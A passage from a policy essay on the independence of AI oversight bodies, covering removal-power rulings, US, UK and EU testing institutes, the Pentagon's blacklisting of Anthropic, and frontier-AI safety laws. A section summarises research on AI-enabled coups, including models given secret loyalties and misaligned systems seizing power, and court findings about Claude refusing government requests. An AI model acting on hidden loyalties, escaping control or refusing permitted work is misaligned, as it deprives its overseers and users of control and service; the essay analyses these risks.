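The doctrine came from a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, in 1933 because they disagreed about policy, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners, because the FTC's work was partly like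 a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress designed many later agencies the same way, usually with several members, fixed and overlapping terms, and seats for both parties.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming that she had neglected her duties. She sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overturned the 1935 decision (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). The constitutional argument is that Article II gives the executive power to the president, and a commission uses that power when it investigates companies and enforces the law against them, so the president must be able to dismiss its members.

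Three justices dissented. Elena Kagan, one of the Court's liberal justices, had argued the opposing case in May 2025, when the majority let the president's dismissals at two other agencies stand while the lawsuits continued. Kagan wrote that Congress had created such bodies on the theory that knowledgeable people from both parties, secure in their posts, would take a longer view of the public good. Presidents of both parties had lived with the arrangement for 90 years. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) described the old precedent as protecting agencies meant to check the president.

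The Supreme Court treats the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, separately. In its May 2025 order, the majority called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Justice Kagan replied that the Fed's independence has the same legal basis as that of other independent agencies. If she is right, the majority made the exception more from fear of what would happen to financial markets than for constitutional reasons.

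An AI regulator could not easily claim the same exception, because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Congress could try to copy the Fed's structure, but the Fed's "quasi-private" part is twelve regional banks owned by the commercial banks they help supervise. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator partly owned by OpenAI and Google. That ownership would protect the regulator from the president but invite capture by the companies.

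Under the ruling, Congress therefore cannot create a commission that writes AI rules, can order a model off the market, and has members the president cannot dismiss over policy. American lawmakers would once have chosen this design. Congress can still set fixed terms and reserve seats for the other party, but the president can dismiss members before their terms end and leave those seats empty. The president could also dismiss the new Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress.

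Some obstacles to political control remain. The Senate has to confirm a permanent successor to a senior official, which makes it harder to install a loyalist, although an administration can go years without a confirmed head, as at CISA. Ordinary civil servants still have some protection against arbitrary dismissal, but the administration has moved to remove it from posts that influence policy. The Court's reasoning also applies much less to people who only measure and report than to officials who use executive power.

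### The case for presidential control

There is a serious democratic argument for the ruling, though many people saw it as a loss for good government. Americans elect the president but not FTC commissioners. If a regulator bans a useful model, or allows one that helps somebody make a pathogen, voters need to know whom to blame, and the president should not be able to say that the decision belonged to someone beyond anyone's control. James Madison made this argument to Congress in 1789, during a debate about who could dismiss the new government's officers, when he said they would all depend on the president, "and the President on the community".

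Job security can also protect a regulator who has been captured by the industry, as Stigler described. A guaranteed seven-year term makes such a regulator more dangerous, because the next president can't remove them, even one elected on a promise to get tough on the industry. Decisions about frontier models also increasingly affect war and espionage, which most democracies leave to elected leaders.

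This argument, like the general case for trusting elected governments, is stronger for decisions about how much risk to accept than for the factual findings behind them. A president who can dismiss a tester for reporting a bad result escapes some of the accountability on which the argument relies. The removal protection before the Court covered both kinds of work, because the same commissioners investigated, made rules and enforced them. Protecting only the officials who measure risk would limit the president's power much less.

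US government bodies that mainly produce measurements also face political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, saying without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The bureau still published the next month's figures on schedule. It had a long-standing calendar of release dates, career staff who compiled the numbers, and thousands of users who would have noticed a gap. CAISI also has capable staff, but it has no established calendar for publishing its results.

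### Britain and the European Union

The British and European bodies face the same five channels with different legal protection.

| Channel | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Serves at the administration's pleasure | A government appointee without special legal protection | A Commission official, protected by EU staff rules but open to reassignment |
| Budget | Annual appropriation and a temporary loan | Part of a ministry's budget | Part of the EU budget, under a seven-year plan |
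| Reporting line | NIST and Commerce, and informally a White House office | The science and technology ministry | The Commission's digital department |
| Publication | Officials reportedly halted model reports in June 2026 | Chooses what to publish, with no general duty | Must protect trade secrets; some duties to give reasons |
| Mandate | Ministerial announcement | Ministerial announcement | The AI Act, which the Commission cannot amend alone |

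The law protects the British institute from political pressure barely better than it protects the American one. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), placed it inside a government ministry and said it was not a regulator. In February 2025 a minister renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. Like Lutnick, the minister did not need a legislative vote to make these changes.

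Yet UK AISI has done better in practice. It publishes its own test results, including comparisons of the cyber abilities of two leading Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. UK AISI also has close ties to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director.

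So closeness to a head of government need not silence a testing body. The UK gave its institute money and staff as well as access, and Leung's double role is public knowledge. British ministers also have less reason to protect American developers from an awkward finding, though they want the companies' investment. But no law secures the institute's position, and a new government could change all of this in a few weeks, so the institute's success is evidence about recent British politics more than about institutional design.

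The EU's AI Office is nearly the reverse. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, created it by a decision in January 2024 as part of one of its own departments rather than as a separate agency. But the Office's task comes from the AI Act, and changing the Act requires the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can send the Office formal alerts about dangerous models. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

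EU treaties forbid the Commission's members to take instructions from any government, which gives the AI Office more protection from Paris or Berlin than CAISI has from the White House. The office has less protection from the Commission itself. The Act requires member states to ensure that their national AI authorities act independently and without bias, but the Commission enforces the rules on the most powerful models while also promoting European industry and negotiating trade with the United States. A trade threat from Washington would reach both the Commission's president and the AI Office's lawyers, because they work for the same institution.

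### Does legal independence work?

Economists have studied this question longest for central banks. Politicians have a motive to press for low interest rates before an election, and researchers can use inflation to compare countries. Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent.

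That is a large gap, but a comparison of 16 countries cannot establish its cause. The economist Adam Posen objected that countries with a strong constituency against inflation both create independent central banks and keep inflation low, so the law might be a result of that opposition rather than the cause of low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s would probably have punished a government that was careless about inflation, regardless of the Bundesbank's legal status.

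Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared central banks' independence in law and in practice in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on criteria such as who appoints the governor, for how long, and on what grounds the government can dismiss them. They also counted how often governors changed. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where the turnover of governors was the better predictor. Argentina was the extreme case. Its governors had a legal term of four years but lasted about one on average, because by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed.

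A later paper, *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson, examines countries before and after they reformed their central banks. Inflation fell most where other institutions placed moderate limits on politicians. Governments under weak limits ignored the new law, while those under strong limits already had fairly sound policy. This suggests that a legal guarantee helps only if courts, legislators or the press will defend it but haven't already made it unnecessary.

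Political pressure can also reach an oversight body without anyone breaking the law. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160, and Bill Clinton had six. Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for loose monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel used that episode to separate pressure from ordinary conversation, and estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises US prices by about 7 or 8%. The estimate depends on a statistical model and on one unusual president. But the Fed had the same legal protection under Nixon as under Clinton, which is a reason to take CAISSI's informal reporting line seriously.

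The evidence on ordinary regulators is thinner and more mixed. Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2013) used a larger sample, with the early departure of agency heads as one sign of political interference, and found that formal independence did make agencies more independent in practice.

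In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik examined some 700 senior appointments at more than 100 Western European regulators and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the agency had more legal independence. A plausible explanation is that ministers take more care to appoint friendly regulators when they can't dismiss them later. Protection against dismissal may therefore shift much of the political pressure to appointments.

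The comparison with central banks probably makes the prospects for AI oversight look better than they are. Everyone who buys groceries notices inflation, so a government that bullies its central bank eventually suffers politically. Hardly anyone can tell whether a government has bullied an AI tester, unless a model later causes a disaster through a flaw that a better test would have caught. An AI oversight body therefore has a greater need than a central bank for rules that make interference visible.

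### What Congress could still do

A legal duty to publish is the most direct remedy for what happened in June. Congress could require the centre to report, within, for example, 30 days of a model's release, which tests it ran, how the model scored against a fixed standard, and how many findings it is withholding and why. Testers could still keep attack methods secret. Career officials could then have refused the instruction to stop publishing because following it would have broken the law, and a missing report would have been obvious once the deadline passed.

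Such duties have limits. A 1990 law requires the US government to publish an assessment of climate change at least every four years. In 2025 the administration dismissed all the scientists working on the next one and took down the website that hosted the earlier ones. A duty works best when somebody can sue over a breach and the body finishes its work before powerful people take an interest in the findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House, would at least write the centre's role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. A minister could then no longer abolish the centre just by announcing it, but could still choose its director.

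Multi-year funding would make it slower and more conspicuous to cut off the centre's money. Congress tried a stronger version with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. Protected funding is of little use to an agency whose own head wants to shrink it. A levy on developers would make the centre less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies, so a mixture is safer than either source alone. If each supplied half the money, neither could close the centre by itself, although either could still do it serious damage.

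Congress could also assign the measuring to a body that answers to Congress. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. Legislators could give an office like this the right to test frontier models and publish the results, but not the power to stop one, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law.

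Legislatures apply pressure too. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science from 1972, under a board with equal numbers from each party. Some critics thought it biased and others thought it slow. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished it by cutting off its funding, which took only one budget vote. A tester that reported to Congress would be safer from the White House, but any new majority could defund it.

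A less obvious flaw in court review is that judges would hear many complaints that a regulator was too strict and few that it was too lenient. A developer whose model the government blocks loses money and can sue. If the government approves a dangerous model too easily, the people at risk usually can't sue, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own. A regulator wary of lawsuits would therefore lean toward approval. Congress could reduce the imbalance by letting anyone sue to enforce the duty to publish if they request a report and don't get it. Freedom-of-information law already works this way, but it exempts classified records, and the June order moved the most sensitive tests into a classified process.

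Dividing appointments among several authorities would help with the problem that Ennser-Jedenastik identified. In Germany, the federal government nominates half of the Bundesbank's six-member board, and the chamber that represents the states nominates the other half. The US constitution makes such a division hard for any body that enforces the law. When Congress let its own leaders choose some members of the Federal Election Commission, the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress can still appoint members of bodies that only investigate and report. For example, congressional leaders of both parties appoint the twelve members of a commission that holds hearings and publishes an annual report on economic and security relations with China.

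A similar commission for AI, with a technical staff and a legal right to test models, could contradict a president who called a dangerous model safe. Someone else would still have to decide whether to stop the model. That could be a federal official or a state regulator, and the president could dismiss only the federal official.

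## How do ties between governments, defence agencies and AI firms affect safety rules?

A government can supervise AI companies poorly even when nobody puts pressure on it, because it often wants something from them. Suppose government testers find that outsiders can trick a model the army uses into leaking military plans. Withdrawing the model would disrupt operations, and announcing the flaw would help the enemy, so even honest officials have reasons to call the flaw tolerable and keep quiet. A government that buys AI can also press a developer to remove a safeguard it finds inconvenient.

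### Contracts, shares, jobs and donations

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The four companies also offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for a dollar or less per agency, presumably hoping that officials would come to depend on them.

These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told a court that losing its business with defence contractors as well could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's leverage comes mostly from its influence over other companies that want to sell to it.

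Governments also have financial interests in the industry. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful AI chip to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, so the government earns money from exports that its security officials may want to restrict. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

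People move between government and AI firms in both directions. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A year later the US Army made executives from OpenAI, Meta and the software company Palantir lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister founded the UK's AI institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. David Sacks joined the White House from his own venture capital firm, with waivers from federal conflict-of-interest rules. Regulators need people who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked for a developer. But an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to treat it leniently. The rules also look selective when Sacks gets a waiver and the White House removes a CAISI director, reportedly for having worked at Anthropic.

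The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund supporting President Trump. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The companies disagree about regulation, which gives the public some protection, but they are all paying to influence the people who will write the rules.

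### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented conflict between a government and an AI developer is the contract dispute between the US government and Anthropic. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

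These two limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. If the Pentagon had broken the limits, Anthropic would probably never have known, so the contract depended heavily on trusting the Pentagon.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its internal AI platform and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

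When Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. If the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a security risk and a supplier the Pentagon needed.

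Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

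Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, gave the formal justification days later in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract talks.

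### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Lawfare noted that no American company was previously known to have received such a designation under either law.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures in March. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models and had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still maintained that it could not trust the company. Lin also found no sign that officials had considered milder measures, which the law requires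 them to do.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

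The courts split partly because the laws are worded differently. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one applied in Washington covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. But the courts also interpreted similar events differently. Lin examined an incident in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. She also noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation.

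Lin's account of the motive seems to me more convincing. Any buyer may insist on a contract term and leave if the seller refuses, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could do so. But that does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business. The government's lawyers later retreated from his announcement. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

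On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, so a legal victory may come too late to restore that business.

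### What the other developers accepted

xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes, with no published exceptions. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It also accepted "all lawful purposes", but said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions.

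OpenAI's published contract language, by contrast, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, and *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered an update of it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the contract's limits. After critics attacked the published wording, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said the NSA could not use its models without a further agreement.

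In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But OpenAI may be better placed to notice a breach than Anthropic was, because it runs its models on its own cloud, with its own monitoring software and security-cleared staff. Outsiders have only the company's description of these controls and a few extracts from the contract.

Google signed a classified agreement in April that allows its AI models to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports. The agreement reportedly says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance a year earlier.

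### Punishing a safeguard, and governing by contract

The dispute exposed two dangers that call for different remedies. The first is that a state can punish a developer for keeping a safeguard. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the Washington ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The industry group CCIA also objects, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk. The second danger is that developers may quietly leave out safeguards, without any public dispute. Other developers will have noticed that Anthropic lost its military work and they gained some, which may discourage the next one from setting a limit.

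A private company can also restrict an elected government through a contract that no voter approved. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a supplier may decline the military's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This objection has some force. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and no Ukrainian or American voter could hold him to account for it. Anthropic's two limits are popular, but another supplier might choose limits that serve its investors.

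The June memorandum deals with the second danger in a way that could make the first worse. It bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves. This makes sense during a battle. But if a developer discovered that a deployed model was deceiving its operators, it could immediately withdraw the model from every civilian customer, while withdrawing it from military use would require permission from the government, the customer most reluctant to lose it.

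### What national-security exemptions leave uninspected

Safety laws often exclude military uses. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved, so the exemption can cover private contractors as well as armies. The Union had limited room to regulate national security because the EU treaties leave it to each member state.

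The exemption depends on the word "exclusively". A model on public sale stays within the Act even if a defence ministry also buys it. The Act does not cover a system built only for an army, but it applies once the police use that system for ordinary law enforcement. The boundary is less clear in practice, because the Act does not define national security and governments have an interest in reading the term broadly. Constantin adds that a European developer refusing a military use could rely only on its contract and would have no regulator to appeal to.

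AI rules commonly exempt some government activities. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt national security activities, and the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States excludes lawful federal activity.

The public may also learn little about the military version of a model from a civilian safety test. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, has weaker monitoring than the commercial model. Its monitoring software gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before use, but the Pentagon is also the customer, and the public can't see the results. Secrecy about targets or weaknesses is easy to justify, but it is harder to justify exempting military models from rules meant to stop them from escaping their operators'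 control or being stolen, since civilians would share the consequences.

### A comparison with China

Chinese developers have closer ties to the state and fewer ways to resist it. A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist national intelligence work. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could shape opinion. However, the rules on generative AI do not cover systems that are not offered to the public, including military ones. State investors also own 1% of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and have a seat on the subsidiary's board.

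The closest Chinese parallel to Anthropic's case is that of Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, but Ma had no realistic way to challenge their motives in court. Anthropic could sue, force officials to produce their records and win in one court, though by then it had lost much of its government business.

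### When state and firm agree

Everything so far assumes that the state and the developer want different things. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what could happen if they worked together, or if one person controlled enough of either. As they write in a summary of the same name, even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and civil servants can stall or leak. AI systems better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could do much of the work of soldiers and officials without ever refusing.

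The paper identifies three ways this could go wrong. First, leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Second, someone involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, which might pass to later models if AI systems help build their successors. Third, a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems for a time, and their lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. Davidson described the possible results in an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025). Plotters might subvert an existing army or build their own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within.

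A head of state has legal authority and commands the armed forces but may lack the most capable models, which the head of an AI company has. An alliance between them would combine these powers and disable the checks Madison described. A regulator can't restrain a developer whose plans the president supports, and the developer won't complain about orders it is happy to follow. The emails and the ultimatum in Anthropic's case became public because the two sides fell out and the dispute led to a lawsuit. Had Anthropic agreed to everything, almost none of these documents would be public.

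The argument depends on two questionable assumptions, that AI will be far better than people at the skills a coup needs and that those skills are enough. Plotters would still have to control buildings, roads and crowds, which takes soldiers or a very large number of robots. This objection is stronger for a military coup than for a takeover by an elected leader who uses AI for surveillance, propaganda and legal manoeuvres, because that leader already commands the police.

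Competition between AI developers is another obstacle for a plotter. Several developers now release models of similar ability within months of one another, so a plotter's advantage might be brief, and rivals could help to defend the constitution. Davidson and colleagues would answer that automated research could widen the gap between developers, though nobody knows whether it will. A government could also merge the leading projects or take control of them.

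People who plot to seize power with AI might not be able to trust the AI either. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that plotters would find it hard to keep humans overseeing the AI while using it to seize power, and that this would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power itself. The risk might deter a careful plotter, but anyone who ignored it would put everyone else in even greater danger.

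Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer would refuse an illegal order. But Katsas warned about models that refuse at the wrong moment, and a commander cannot easily tell in advance whether a refusal would stop a coup or lose a battle. Legislators could reduce this conflict by publicly defining a few prohibited orders, and testers could check before deployment that the model refuses those and very little else. Some people would still need to be able to change the model's instructions, and someone would have to monitor them too.

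Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a coup of this kind is. Precautions can be justified without an estimate, because several, such as checking models for hidden loyalties, would also help against ordinary sabotage by a foreign spy.

### The case for close ties

Cutting the links between governments and developers would also make people less safe, because some dangers can be tested for only by people with access to secret information. Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to build a filter that separates harmless questions about nuclear physics from dangerous ones. In early tests, the filter classified 96% of questions correctly. No company could have safely gathered the necessary expertise by itself, and the test questions were too sensitive for a university to publish.

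Governments also know which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal models. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June memorandum told agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. That is difficult without regular contact with developers. Existing relationships also save time. In spring 2026, before Anthropic let outsiders use its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, it briefed senior officials at several agencies. It was suing the government at the time, which suggests that cooperation on security can survive a serious dispute about contract terms.

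These arguments support sharing information, but none of them requires the agency that buys a model to be the only judge of its safety.

### Opening the relationship to others

Publishing contract terms would have few drawbacks, because governments could release the permitted uses, prohibited uses and procedure for exceptions while keeping targets and technical details secret. OpenAI tightened its agreement within days of publishing part of it, which suggests that publication works. But published terms show only what the parties promised, and a vague phrase such as "appropriate human oversight" can leave a lot unclear.

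Checking whether they keep those promises requires outsiders with security clearance. One model is Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects the intelligence agencies' surveillance. A similar office for AI could sample military prompts, test the versions actually in use and report publicly on how many breaches it found. The American record is discouraging. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members have clearance to review counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. An agency could also end an inspection by withdrawing the inspector's clearance, if it has the power to do so.

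Legislators could review the contracts in closed session, but they would need to insist on answers. The law used against Anthropic in San Francisco already required Hegseth to notify Congress. He wrote to several committees, but Lin found that his letters did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered. Congress could require a committee vote before such a designation against an American company takes effect, with a short exception for emergencies.

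Congress could also settle the original dispute by law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. If the bill became law, elected legislators would set the limits, and the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers. Inspectors with security clearance would still have to examine classified systems to check whether the Pentagon was complying.

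## How can one rule bind every developer above a risk threshold?

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic burdened one company and benefited its competitors. A general rule imposes the same duties on every developer that meets a set criterion, such as training a model with more than 10^26 operations. An official who wants to use such a rule to punish a critic must also burden companies the government favors, and those companies will complain.

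The argument predates AI. In 1949 the US Supreme Court upheld a New York City ban on most advertising on delivery trucks. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but warned that officials who may "pick and choose only a few to whom they will apply legislation" escape the political retribution they would face for burdening many people. The US Constitution also bars legislators from punishing particular people by statute without a trial.

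General rules are also easier for outsiders to check than case-by-case decisions. If two developers have both crossed the risk threshold and only one has published the safety plan the law requires, anyone can see that the regulator has not enforced the law against the other. Officials vetted GPT-5.6 case by case in June 2026, so they could have justified treating it differently from another model by saying that the two posed different risks.

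This protection is weaker in AI than in most industries because so few companies train the largest models. A legislator could write a rule for "any developer founded in 2021 and headquartered in San Francisco", which would sound general but apply to almost no one but Anthropic. The choice of coverage threshold, the measurable line above which a rule applies, therefore matters a great deal.

### Four laws with numerical thresholds

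The European Union and three US states now have laws that bind every developer above a risk threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The developer must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is much lower, at 10^23 operations, and developers of these models mainly have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

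California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's main one and also divide developers by revenue. Under *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy both thresholds. They also copy California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes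 over $1 billion in damage.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025; full enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
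| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Added duties | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the line | Send summaries of internal risks to a state office, normally every three months | Register, disclose major owners, share the regulator's costs | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

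All three states reserve their main fines for large developers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* notes that New York forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce this against them. A draft federal bill, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), could override all three laws for three years.

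### Where officials regain their discretion

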